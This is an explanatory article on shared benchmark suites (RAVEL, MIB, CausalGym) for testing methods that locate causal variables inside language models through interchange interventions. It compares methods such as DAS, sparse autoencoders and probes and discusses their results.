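# Shared benchmark suites for localizing causal variables in language models

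## What it means to locate a causal variable, and why shared test suites were built

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computation behind those predictions. A recurring problem in the field is finding where a model stores information that it then uses, such as the country a city belongs to or whether an addition needs a carry. Researchers call such a quantity a causal variable, and they have many methods for locating one. A benchmark suite tests those methods on the same models and inputs, using the same experiment on the model's internals. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built one, *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), around facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other entities. A year later, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues presented *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability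 Benchmark), which includes part of RAVEL and adds tasks such as two-digit arithmetic.

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of all the models in these suites, each layer reads the vectors at the token positions and adds something to them. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one token position for a particular input. Llama2-7B, the model on which Huang and colleagues compared their methods, has 32 layers, and each activation in its residual stream contains 4,096 numbers.

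Information about the input can only reach the output through the residual stream. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) point out in *CausalGym* that it must therefore be present at some token position in every layer. It is hard to locate because the 4,096 numbers are unlabeled and a single number usually helps represent several concepts, so there may be no one number that stands for "continent" or "country".

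For years the usual tool was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019 and describes its product as a catalogue of information present in activations. Finding a property there doesn't show that the model uses it, because activations hold many by-products of earlier computation, and a probe can detect one even if no later layer uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites work in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the model's training task did not require. To learn whether a model uses a property, a researcher has to change it and observe the output.

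### Swapping one feature between two prompts

The standard way to make that change is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a base input and replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from a run on a second prompt, the counterfactual input (called the source input in CausalGym).

Huang and colleagues use two cities to illustrate how to locate a causal variable. The base input is "Paris is in the continent of", which the model completes with "Europe". The counterfactual input is "Tokyo is a large city", which does not ask about continents. The researcher records the activation at the word "Tokyo", then runs the base input again and, at the word "Paris" in the same layer, overwrites part of the activation with the corresponding part from the Tokyo run. The remaining layers run as usual. If the model now outputs "Asia", that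 is evidence that the copied part carries the city's continent and that the model uses it.

A method could also get "Asia" by copying everything about Tokyo, so another run copies the same part into "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it turns into "Japanese", the copied part holds the language along with the continent, and the method has found something broader than the intended variable.

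What "part of an activation" means needs some care, because the part is seldom a subset of the original numbers. A featurizer F is a function that re-expresses an activation in new coordinates, for instance by rotating it, and a feature is the set of those new coordinates that a method claims to hold the variable. Write h(b) for the activation on the base input, h(c) for the activation on the counterfactual input, and Π for the chosen set of coordinates. The intervention then has four steps:

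1. Featurize both activations: z(b) = F(h(b)) and z(c) = F(h(c)).
2. Build z′ by taking the coordinates in Π from z(c) and all the others from z(b).
3. Invert the featurizer: h′ = F⁻¹(z′).
4. Put h′ in the place of h(b) and continue the forward pass to the output.

A toy activation of two numbers shows why the change of coordinates matters. Suppose the activation is (1, 3) for Paris and (5, 1) for Tokyo, and the model stores the continent in the sum and the language in the difference. Copying Tokyo's first number into the Paris run gives (5, 3), whose sum of 8 and difference of 2 match neither city. A featurizer that outputs the sum and difference turns the activations into (4, −2) for Paris and (6, 4) for Tokyo. Swapping Tokyo's first coordinate into Paris gives (6, −2), and inverting the featurizer gives (2, 4). This vector has Tokyo's sum and Paris's difference, so the model should answer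 "Asia" and "French", even though the Tokyo activation contains neither 2 nor 4.

When the featurizer is a rotation, the feature is a linear subspace. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) write the intervention as a projection, so that the new activation equals the counterfactual activation within the subspace and the base activation outside it. A rotation is also exactly invertible. A featurizer that loses information alters the activation even when nothing is swapped, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the variable. Huang and colleagues raise this caveat about sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many and reconstruct them imperfectly.

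Researchers copy the feature's value from another prompt instead of choosing a number because no input ever produces most of the numbers they could choose, and a model's response to such values is little evidence of how it ordinarily operates. Copying from a real prompt avoids this problem for the feature itself, but the combination of Tokyo's feature with the rest of Paris's activation may still be one that no prompt produces. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite work by Grant and colleagues from the same year showing that interventions can push internal states outside the network's usual range and activate pathways that otherwise stay hidden. A successful swap is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the model computes its ordinary answers through the same feature.

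### When a feature matches a variable

Basic geography is enough to see that "Asia" is the right answer after the swap, but a general test needs a rule that gives the right answer for every pair of prompts and every variable. The suites get that rule from a high-level causal model, a small explicit algorithm whose variables are hypotheses about what the language model computes. In RAVEL, the causal model is little more than a table of entities and their attributes, plus the instruction to output the attribute the prompt asks for.

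MIB includes two-digit addition, with the carry as a variable to locate. A high-level model of the task adds the ones digits, sets the carry to 1 if the result reaches ten and to 0 otherwise, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. On 13 + 25 the carry is 0 and the output is 38. On 27 + 46 the carry is 1 and the output is 73. If the high-level model runs on 13 + 25 with the carry forced to 1, its value on 27 + 46, the output is 48, which is the correct sum for neither pair.

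A feature matches the carry variable if copying it from the run on 27 + 46 into the run on 13 + 25 makes the model output 48, and if copying it also gives the predicted output for many other pairs. If the feature also encodes other information about 27 + 46, the answer will tend to move towards 73, and if the model ignores the feature, the answer will stay at 38. The test is demanding because the model must produce an answer that it would give to neither prompt on its own.

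The theory behind the test is called causal abstraction. A high-level model is a faithful abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into high-level terms gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the high-level model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory and uses it to describe many interpretability methods in a common language, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace by training on the results of interchange interventions. This common language allows a suite to test such different methods with the same experiment.

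Perfect agreement between a large language model and a high-level causal model is unrealistic. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that work on large models aims for approximate abstraction instead. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the language model outputs what the causal model predicts.

Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA compares only outputs, not the algorithm's inner steps, so two algorithms that predict the same outputs under the same intervention would give a feature the same score. A high IIA for the carry therefore supports the claim that the feature behaves like a carry when someone swaps it, but is much weaker support for the claim that the model adds numbers the way the algorithm does. They also object that an investigator has to commit to an algorithm before studying the model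 that supposedly implements it, which rules out studying behaviors for which nobody can write an algorithm. Their alternative requires only a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. Having to write the algorithm first is less of a problem for a shared suite than for an individual study, since the suite's designers write it once for everybody, but any flaw in it then affects all the methods.

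### What a method hands in and what a suite fixes

A localization method can work in any way internally, but it must output a site, a featurizer with its inverse, and a feature. The site is where the intervention happens, either a layer and token position in the residual stream or the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions). The featurizer transforms the activation at that site, and the feature is a list of coordinates in the transformed activation. In MIB, as Mueller and colleagues describe it, a submission can supply all three for every layer. For the carry, a submission might consist of the residual stream at the last token of the prompt in some layer, a rotation of that activation, and the first few coordinates after the rotation.

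Very different methods can fit this format. One may train a probe and treat the directions it relies on as the feature. Another may learn its coordinates from the model's outputs under intervention, and a third may use only unlabeled activations. All of them produce a set of coordinates to swap. A method can also skip the search for a feature by using the activation as is and selecting every coordinate. Suites include this full-vector baseline to show the effect of copying the whole activation.

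A benchmark suite fixes the language model and prompts, the high-level causal model, the counterfactual inputs paired with each base input, the training and test examples, and the formula for scoring outputs. Some suites also limit which sites a method can search. Huang and colleagues, for example, searched only the last token of the entity's name. Any of these choices can change which method scores best, so when each research group makes its own, a difference between two published scores may come from those choices rather than the methods.

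### From one-off comparisons to shared suites

At the start of 2024, Arora and colleagues wrote that researchers had tested new interpretability methods only on "one-off datasets", and they built CausalGym to address this. They converted an existing collection of grammar tests into 29 tasks made of paired sentences. In one pair, "The author near the senators" calls for "is" and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are"; only the number of the subject changes. They used each of seven methods to find a single direction in the residual stream, then swapped the coordinate along that direction. The score was a log odds-ratio, which measures how far the swap moves the model's preference from one verb form to the other. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

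DAS easily outscored the other methods, averaging 9.95 on the largest model against 3.42 for the linear probe in second place. But DAS was the only method that trained on the model's outputs, and Arora and colleagues suspected that it could force an effect even where the model had no mechanism to find. They therefore borrowed a control from research on probes. They replaced the two correct next words with arbitrary ones, "dog" and "give", fitted each method again, and subtracted the effect on this meaningless task from the effect on the real one. After the subtraction, the linear probe scored higher than DAS on the largest model, 3.79 to 2.48.

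Tanyel and Ayvaz have since reanalyzed CausalGym's published results, using the effect of copying the entire activation as the reference point. DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as full copying, which is odd because the entire activation contains the direction DAS found. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation pushes the output back, and training that keeps rewarding larger effects will favor such parts. They argue that this is why DAS outscores full copying in CausalGym, not that DAS found a better location.

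CausalGym's paired sentences differ in only one respect, so they can't show whether a swap disturbs anything else. RAVEL, also from 2024, focuses on that question, which is why its example checks that the language for Paris stays the same. Huang and colleagues gave a similar reason for building it. They expected methods that re-express activations in new coordinates to beat methods that select sets of neurons, but nobody had measured whether they did. They compared the methods on one model and encouraged others to repeat the comparison on any new model before choosing a method for it.

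*MIB* (2025) argues that researchers often compared new methods with old ones in ad hoc evaluations whose metrics might not generalize. Its causal-variable track widens the comparison by combining the city portion of RAVEL with four other tasks, from two-digit arithmetic to grade-school science questions, and by using models from several developers. A separate circuit-localization track covers methods that identify which model components, and which connections between them, perform a task.

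BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, then turned the suite into a competition, announcing a shared task in May 2025 with results due on August 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods from four teams. Only one team entered the causal-variable track, and both of its methods were modifications of DAS. The organizers kept the leaderboard open afterwards. For its 2026 edition, BlackboxNLP added a special track on whether interpretability results are reproducible and reliable. MIB is still used to evaluate methods. In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis ran their method on it and found that, without a hand-built set of prompt pairs, the method performed on par with supervised alignment given the same amount of data and training.

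## The variables that each suite asks methods to find

RAVEL's variables are facts about entities, MIB's are mostly intermediate steps in a short procedure, and CausalGym's are grammatical contrasts. The suites' designers derived most of these variables from the tasks rather than from the internals of the models they would test, so a model may lack a variable that every method is supposed to find.

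### Facts about entities in RAVEL

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL from five types of entity with 23 attributes in all. Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type, so a researcher can swap any attribute between any two cities, for example. The numbers in brackets show how many distinct values each attribute takes.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes (distinct values) |
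|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country (158), continent (6), language (159), timezone (267), latitude (122), longitude (317) |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field (7), award year (118), birth year (145), country of birth (81), gender (4) |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular (986 each) |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | biological category (29), color (12), size (4), texture (2) |
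| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty (650), gender bias (9), industry (280), work location (128) |

A prompt template is a text with a gap for the entity's name. Some templates are ordinary phrases that stop just before the answer. Others are formatted like a data file, with a complete record pairing Paris with France, followed by a record for another city that breaks off where the country should come. Training data may contain many such facts in that form. The suite also includes Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity without prompting for any of its attributes, which are used only as counterfactual inputs. For their tests on Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues cut the list of 6,828 entities to the 2,800 whose attributes the model predicted most accurately.

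Most of the values come from reference lists, but a few depend on the model. For instance, the "gender bias" of an occupation is the gendered word the model produces after an opening such as "The [occupation] left early because".

Huang and colleagues chose the attributes of a city because they are related in different ways. Country entails continent, so a city in Japan must be in Asia, but a city in Asia could be in many countries. A timezone such as Asia/Kolkata makes the country easy to guess but does not logically determine it. Latitude and longitude are the least correlated of these pairs, but both are the same kind of number. A method can fail differently on each pair. The subspace it finds for the country may also encode the continent, because the two nearly always change together. The subspace it finds for latitude may encode something like "the number to say next", which would work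 for longitude too.

RAVEL's causal model is a table of entities and attributes, with no links between attributes such as country and continent. If a researcher swaps Tokyo's country into a prompt about Paris, the causal model therefore predicts a French-speaking city that is in Japan and in Europe. A language model might instead infer the continent from the country. Changing that model's country variable would then change the continent too, so a method that correctly located the variable would get a lower score on RAVEL.

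Llama2-7B represents some attributes closer together than others. When Huang and colleagues swapped the continent feature that DAS had learned, the timezone also changed in 62% of cases. Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which is also trained to leave other attributes unchanged, removed most of these side effects but still could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods struggled with the same pairs despite their different training objectives, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model. The result for latitude and longitude is more surprising because a city's latitude is a poor predictor of its longitude. A shared format for numbers, or a single representation of the city's location, would explain this result better than correlation does.

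### Steps in a procedure in MIB

MIB's causal-variable track uses three of RAVEL's 23 attributes (the country, continent and language of cities) and RAVEL's causal model. The track's other four tasks have variables that a model would have to work out from the prompt.

Two of these tasks are multiple-choice tests. In the simpler one, MCQA (multiple-choice question answering), the questions are about the colors of objects and the prompt contains the answer. Arad and colleagues explain that this isolates the skill of answering multiple-choice questions from knowledge of the subject. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, the prompt states that coconuts are brown, asks what color they are, and lists four colors labeled X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the right output is "C".

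The causal model for this task finds the option that matches the question, records its position, and outputs the label at that position. It has two variables to locate: the answer position (here, second) and the answer token (here, "C"). Suppose that the counterfactual input is another question, with the labels K, B, Q and D and the right option in fourth place. The two variables then predict different outputs for the coconut prompt:

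- If a researcher swaps the answer position, the model should choose the fourth coconut option and output "A".
- If a researcher swaps the answer token, the model should output "D", a label that the coconut prompt doesn't contain.

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of grade-school science questions with four options. The causal-variable track uses its Easy portion, with the same causal model and the same two variables. Only the first step differs, because choosing the right option now requires some knowledge of science. Researchers can therefore test whether a method that finds the answer position in a question about coconuts also finds it when the question requires such knowledge.

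In two-digit addition the variable is the carry, with the causal model described earlier.

The last task is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the language model should complete with "Mary". The causal model has two variables, the name that occurs twice and the position of that name, and uses them to predict how strongly the language model prefers one name to the other. IOI is among the most studied tasks in mechanistic interpretability, partly because even small models do well on it.

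MIB uses four language models: Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. Not every model appears on every task, because the suite concentrates on combinations in which the model answers at least 75% of the prompts correctly. The number of examples available to methods that need training varies even more than model size: 110 for the color questions, 2,251 for ARC (Easy), 10,000 for IOI, 34,400 for addition and 100,000 for the city attributes. A method that needs many examples could therefore do badly on the color questions even if the answer position is easy to find.

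### Grammatical contrasts in CausalGym

Arora and colleagues took 28 of CausalGym's 29 tasks from SyntaxGym, a collection of tests of whether language models have human-like expectations about grammar, and wrote the remaining one themselves. In each task, the paired sentences, known as minimal pairs, differ in one variable with two values. The tasks fall into five groups:

| Group | Tasks | Example of a pair | Next word |
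|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The guard / guards behind the managers | is / are |
| Licensing (words that need a particular context) | 7 | No / The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown | any / some |
| Garden path effects (openings that invite a wrong parse) | 6 | The infant who was brought / brought the sandwich from the kitchen | by / full stop |
| Gross syntactic state (main or subordinate clause) | 4 | While the / The lawyers lost the plans | they / full stop |
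| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know that / what the uncle grabbed | him / full stop |

Arora and colleagues had to adapt SyntaxGym because its tests measure how low a probability a model assigns to ungrammatical sentences, and each has fewer than 50 items, too few to train a method and test it on new examples. They kept only the grammatical sentences and divided them into aligned regions, such as the subject, the preposition and the distracting noun. They could then generate as many sentence pairs as they needed by recombining regions from different sentences. Each method was trained on 400 examples per task and tested on 100 new ones.

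In the formula for CausalGym's log odds-ratio, b is the base input and s the counterfactual input, y_b and y_s are the next words that they call for, p is the ordinary model and p* is the model under intervention:

log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p*(y_s | b, s) / p*(y_b | b, s) ]

If "is" is four times as likely as "are" in the model's output before the swap, and "are" is twice as likely as "is" after it, the score is log(4 × 2), about 2.1. A swap with no effect scores 0. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took a method's largest average effect across the sentence regions, then averaged these values over the layers.

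On the largest of the nine Pythia models, DAS's average score corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 21,000, and the linear probe's to multiplying them by about 31. With the control that uses arbitrary next words, the probe leads in every Pythia model with at least 160 million parameters. DAS leads in the three smaller models, clearly in the smallest and narrowly in the other two.

### The suites side by side

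The last column of the table lists the grounds for expecting a model to contain the variable before anyone runs a localization method.

| Suite and task | Variables | Language models | Kind of answer | Prior evidence that the variable exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 23 attributes of five entity types | Llama2-7B | Word, number or short phrase | Studies suggesting that the last token of a name gathers facts about the entity |
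| MIB: color questions (MCQA) | Answer position, answer token | MIB's four, where accurate enough | Label of an option | A few studies of how models answer multiple-choice questions |
| MIB: ARC (Easy) | Answer position, answer token | As above | Label of an option | Analogy with the color questions |
| MIB: two-digit addition | Carry | As above | Number | Studies of arithmetic in language models |
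| MIB: city attributes | Country, continent, language | As above | Word | RAVEL's results on Llama2-7B |
| MIB: IOI | Repeated name, its position | As above | One of two names | Detailed studies of the task since 2023 |
| CausalGym | 29 two-valued grammatical contrasts | Nine Pythia models, 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters | One of two next words | The model's accuracy, on average 62% (smallest) to 89% (largest) |

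The evidence is strongest for IOI, where researchers had already studied the model's internals in detail. For CausalGym, the evidence is mostly behavioral. A model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are" must in some way use whether the subject is singular or plural, but its correct choices don't show whether a single direction in the residual stream represents this.

### Is the variable there at all?

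A low score shows that a method failed to find the carry only if the language model computes a carry, and the model may add in some other way. One defense of the suites is that each test concerns a single variable. Arad and colleagues require only that intervening on that variable in the causal model has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the language model, so researchers may be able to score a variable even when the full causal model is only partly right.

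That defense covers mistakes about how a language model arrives at a variable, but not mistakes about what it does with the variable afterwards. Suppose that a language model answers the coconut question by ruling out the three wrong colors, whereas the causal model looks for the matching one. Both arrive at the second position and then read off the label there, so swapping the position has the same predicted result and the error is harmless. Now suppose that the language model instead ties each label to its color as it reads the list, and retrieves the label that goes with "brown". It would answer every question correctly without ever representing a position, so no method could find one.

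In RAVEL, the main doubt is whether the model stores a fact separately, rather than whether it knows the fact. Huang and colleagues write that they do not know in advance how far a model's attributes can be separated, and that a perfect score may be impossible. They treat a failure to separate two attributes as information about the model.

Some of their other results suggest that the attributes differ considerably in this respect. They trained linear probes on activations from layer 7 of Llama2-7B and tested them on entities held out from training. The probes identified a city's continent 96% of the time and its country 78% of the time, but its latitude only 18% of the time. For laureates, they identified gender 93% of the time and birth year 1% of the time. Yet the model recalls the laureates' attributes with 94.3% accuracy on the filtered data, so it has access to most of this information.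 It may retrieve each person's birth year separately, or assemble it in a later layer, without any layer 7 direction that represents birth year for everyone.

Each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense, so a probe never sees the correct label for a new verb during training, and an accuracy of zero is unsurprising. Because each past tense identifies a single verb, it may not be a separate variable in the model. To pass RAVEL's test, a method must make the model give the past tense of one verb and the third-person form of another. But the model might store only which verb it is reading and form the past tense when a prompt asks for it, in which case there is no separate past-tense variable to swap.

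One could answer that none of this matters for a comparison of methods, because a missing variable is missing for all of them. Huang and colleagues argue along these lines that, among methods faithful to the model, one may prefer those that separate attributes better. The condition about faithfulness is essential, and CausalGym's results show why. One of its tasks contrasts "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with the same opening after "The", which call for "ever" and "never". In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, the results for this task and two others were as follows:

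| Task (Pythia, 14 million parameters) | Model's accuracy | DAS | Linear probe | Copying the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ever" or "never" after a negated subject | 38% | 5.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "is" or "are" with a distracting noun in between | 77% | 3.47 | 3.15 | 3.28 |
| Garden path with or without a comma | 83% | 5.93 | 0.56 | 2.07 |

On the first task, the model's accuracy is below chance, and copying the entire activation hardly changes its preference, so there is little sign that it uses negation to choose between "ever" and "never". The probe finds almost nothing, but DAS has a larger effect here than on the singular and plural verbs, which the model handles fairly well. When the variable is missing, methods that can produce an effect of their own therefore have an advantage. Arora and colleagues' control with arbitrary words removes most of this advantage on the first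 task, but DAS still scores 1.13 and the probe 0.12. Low accuracy is also an imperfect warning sign, because DAS scores far above full copying even on the garden path task, where the model is usually right.

Arora and colleagues used checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to follow two grammatical rules through training. For the choice between "any" and "some", an effect first appeared after 1,000 training steps, at the opening "No" or "The" and at the main verb that ends the prompt. Over the next 2,000 steps, it spread to words in between. However, DAS found some effect at every checkpoint, including the one before training, when the weights were random and the model could not have learned any grammar. Running a method on an untrained copy of the model would therefore test, with little compute, how much the method can find when the model has learned nothing.

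The choice of featurizer also matters. Muratore and Mathis restrict their method to linear maps because non-linear alignments "weaken what a successful abstraction certifies". A sufficiently flexible featurizer could itself build the variable from whatever information the activation contains. But a model may store a variable in a non-linear form, which a linear method would miss. Arad and colleagues credit non-linear projections with part of the improvement on MIB's causal-variable track in the 2025 competition, but the higher scores alone can't show whether the projections found variables the model stores non-linearly or built them.

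Muratore and Mathis also offer a partial check that needs no intervention. The researcher lists the possible answers for a prompt, one for each value of the variable, and adds up the probabilities that the unmodified model gives them. In their coconut example, a model that assigns 0.70 to "C" and 0.05 to each of the other three labels has a total of 0.85, so the list covers most of what it might output. A low total would mean that the values don't even describe the model's behavior. A high total rules out this problem with little work, but it doesn't show that the variable exists inside the model. The list is easier to write for the answer position, where the researcher copies the labels from the prompt, than for the carry, where the researcher has to do the addition with and without the carry.

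A suite's definition of a variable may be slightly off even when the model has a similar variable. In a causal model for multiple choice, the variable is the position of the correct option, but a language model that answers incorrectly presumably represents the position of the option it is about to choose. Muratore and Mathis trained their method on science questions using only the model's own answers. The resulting subspace tracked those answers, including the wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did. The two positions differ only when the model answers incorrectly, so testing which one a feature represents requires questions the model gets wrong.

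## The baseline methods and how each is fitted

Localization methods differ mainly in the data they use to choose a featurizer and a feature. Huang and colleagues ran eight methods on Llama2-7B. *MIB* has five baselines from the same families, but methods with the same name often use different procedures in the two studies.

### Coordinates learned from activations alone

The full-vector baseline needs no fitting, and its intervention is the same whether the researcher is looking for the continent or the language.

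Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Huang and colleagues recorded activations for the training prompts, rescaled each coordinate to the same variance, and used the principal components as new coordinates. PCA does not show which components encode an attribute such as continent, so they trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the new coordinates. They trained it with an L1 penalty, which pushes the less useful weights to zero, and used the coordinates whose weights exceeded a small threshold as the feature.

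At every penalty strength, this classifier mostly chose the components with the most variance. For most attributes, the largest feature also scored best, probably because the high-variance directions carry information about many attributes at once, so a small set of them doesn't isolate any one attribute.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a longer list of features f from the activation h, then reconstructs the activation from them:

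f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁),  ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖₂ + ‖f‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity, so most features are zero on any one input. Huang and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features for each entity type, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity from the training set. They then chose features with the same kind of L1 classifier they used for PCA.

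PCA and the SAE are both listed as having no supervision. Their coordinates are learned without attribute labels, but the classifier that selected among those coordinates used the labels.

### The adversarial probe

The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) uses the labels to find the directions themselves. Let the rows of W be k perpendicular directions of length one. Then (I − WᵀW)h is the activation with everything along those directions removed. A linear classifier θ tries to predict the attribute from what remains, while W is adjusted to make the prediction as hard as possible:

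min over θ, max over W:  Σ CE(θᵀ(I − WᵀW)h, attribute of the entity)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier assigns a high probability to the right answer. The k directions in W are the feature, because removing them worsens the classifier's predictions most.

Fitting RLAP doesn't involve the language model's output, so, like other probes, it can pick out a direction that the model doesn't use. It can also miss a direction that the model uses but that isn't necessary for classification.

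### Coordinates chosen or learned from interventions

Differential binary masking (DBM) keeps the original coordinates and learns which ones to copy. It has one adjustable number per coordinate, collected in a list m. During training the activation is a blend of the base and counterfactual activations:

h′ = (1 − σ(m/T)) ∘ h(b) + σ(m/T) ∘ h(c)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Lowering the temperature T during training pushes each σ(m/T) towards 0 or 1, so that by the end a coordinate either stays as it was or takes the counterfactual value. The weights of the language model stay fixed throughout. Training adjusts only m, to minimize

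L = CE(output after the swap, attribute of the counterfactual entity) + λ‖m‖₁

The second term is meant to keep the mask small. Huang and colleagues got the best results with λ at about 0.001.

A mask can only select among the existing coordinates. In the earlier toy example, Paris was (1, 3) and Tokyo was (5, 1), with the continent in the sum and the language in the difference. The mask can produce only (1, 3), (5, 3), (1, 1) or (5, 1). None of these has both Tokyo's sum of 6 and Paris's difference of −2, so DBM cannot separate continent from language, however long it is trained.

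Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions from the same kind of data. In its original form it learns a full rotation and swaps the first k rotated coordinates. For Llama2-7B that would mean 4,096 perpendicular vectors, so Huang and colleagues learned only the k that make up the feature. With these as the rows of W, the intervention is

h′ = (I − WᵀW)h(b) + WᵀW h(c)

The first term is the base activation with the feature removed, and the second is the feature's part of the counterfactual activation. In the toy example, the single row of W should be (1, 1)/√2. Removing that direction from Paris leaves (−1, 1), Tokyo's part along it is (3, 3), and the total is (2, 4), the vector with Tokyo's sum and Paris's difference. DAS starts from random directions and has to find this one by minimizing

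L_Cause = CE(output after the swap, attribute of the counterfactual entity)

A mask over Llama2-7B's activation has 4,096 parameters to learn, while DAS with 512 directions has about two million. This flexibility lets DAS find features that no mask can isolate, but it also makes it easier to produce an effect where the model has no mechanism, as in CausalGym's results.

Methods trained on interventions also need more compute, because every training step runs the language model. On one GPU, 1,000 training pairs took about 35 seconds for DBM and 50 seconds for DAS with 128 directions. The SAE processed 100,000 stored activations in about 100 seconds.

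### Training a feature to leave other attributes alone

L_Cause rewards changing the target attribute and contains no penalty for changing anything else. If copying the language along with the continent makes "Asia" slightly more likely, DAS will copy both. Huang and colleagues therefore added a term for each of the other attributes. For an attribute A*, such as language, the swap should leave the base entity's value in place:

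L_Iso(A*) = CE(output after the swap on a prompt about A*, the base entity's value of A*)

Multi-task DAS (MDAS) minimizes L_Cause plus the average of L_Iso over the other attributes. For a city's continent, the loss is one term for changing the continent plus the average of five terms for preserving the country, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. Multi-task DBM (MDBM) makes the same change to DBM. MDBM worked better without the λ penalty, since the extra terms already discourage copying unnecessary coordinates.

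The effect shows in the scores for cities absent from training. Cause is the percentage of swaps that changed the target attribute as intended, and Iso is the percentage that left another attribute unchanged. Both are averages over the six city attributes.

| Method | Data used to fit the feature | Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Activations, then attribute labels | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| SAE | Activations, then attribute labels | 23.7 | 81.9 |
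| RLAP | Activations with attribute labels | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| DBM | Swaps that should change the answer | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| DAS | Swaps that should change the answer | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDBM | Swaps that should change it and swaps that should not | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| MDAS | Swaps that should change it and swaps that should not | 57.1 | 89.8 |

MDAS scores 16 points lower than DAS on Cause and 38 points higher on Iso. The SAE's high Iso score is less impressive than it looks, because a swap that has no effect also leaves every other attribute unchanged.

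The extra terms can also stop a method from changing the attribute it targets. For the past tense of verbs that were absent from training, DAS changed the answer as intended in 92% of cases but preserved other attributes in only 12%. MDAS preserved them in 88% but changed the past tense in only 1%. If Llama2-7B has no separate past-tense variable, a method can easily meet one of the two objectives, preserving other attributes, by changing almost nothing.

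MDAS had the highest average in RAVEL on both new entities and new prompts. It was also the only DAS variant whose training objective matched both halves of the score.

### The same names in MIB

The SAE baseline in *MIB* differs from Huang and colleagues' version in its training data, feature selection and treatment of reconstruction error.

The SAEs come from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections trained on general text. Huang and colleagues' SAE was trained only on sentences about the relevant kind of entity, at the exact site of the intervention, so all its features could represent differences between cities, for example. A general-purpose SAE has had much more training but may have few features for the variable being studied. The public SAEs better test what a researcher gets by downloading one, and they need no training data from the benchmark.

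MIB chooses features with a mask trained on interventions, which should help the SAE. RAVEL used an L1 classifier, which needs only enough features to predict the attribute and can drop one of two features that carry the same information. A swap then leaves the dropped feature at its base value, and the model may keep using it. This could be one reason the SAE in RAVEL changed so few answers. Training a mask on the model's output favors including both features.

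MIB's new selection step also makes the comparison fairer, because the same mask training selects among neurons (the activation's original coordinates), principal components and SAE features. RAVEL used a classifier to select SAE features but intervention training to select neurons, so the gap between them reflected both the type of feature and the selection method.

MIB's third change is to add back the error e(b) = h(b) − ĥ(b), the part of the base input's activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The corresponding error on the counterfactual input is e(c). Huang and colleagues passed the SAE's output to the next layer as it was, which discards the error. With e(b) added back, the model receives its original activation exactly when no features are swapped.

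This protects the information that should stay the same, but it limits how much a swap can transfer. Even if the mask selects every feature, the result is

h′ = ĥ(c) + e(b) = h(c) − e(c) + e(b)

Anything about the variable that lies in the error keeps its base value. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried both options for *SAEBench*, a suite for comparing SAEs with each other, and chose to leave the error out. Adding it back lowered the Cause score and often reduced the average of Cause and Iso by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, as one would expect if the error contained some of the base entity's attributes. The loss is small compared with most of the gaps between methods, so adding the error back is unlikely by itself to explain the SAE's low rank in MIB.

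"DAS" also refers to more than one procedure. In RAVEL, it trains only on prompts about the target attribute. In MIB, it trains on the output that the causal model predicts for each pair of prompts. Half of MIB's test prompts for a city attribute ask about a different attribute, where the correct output is the original answer. If the training pairs have the same mix, MIB's DAS for cities is close to what Huang and colleagues call MDAS.

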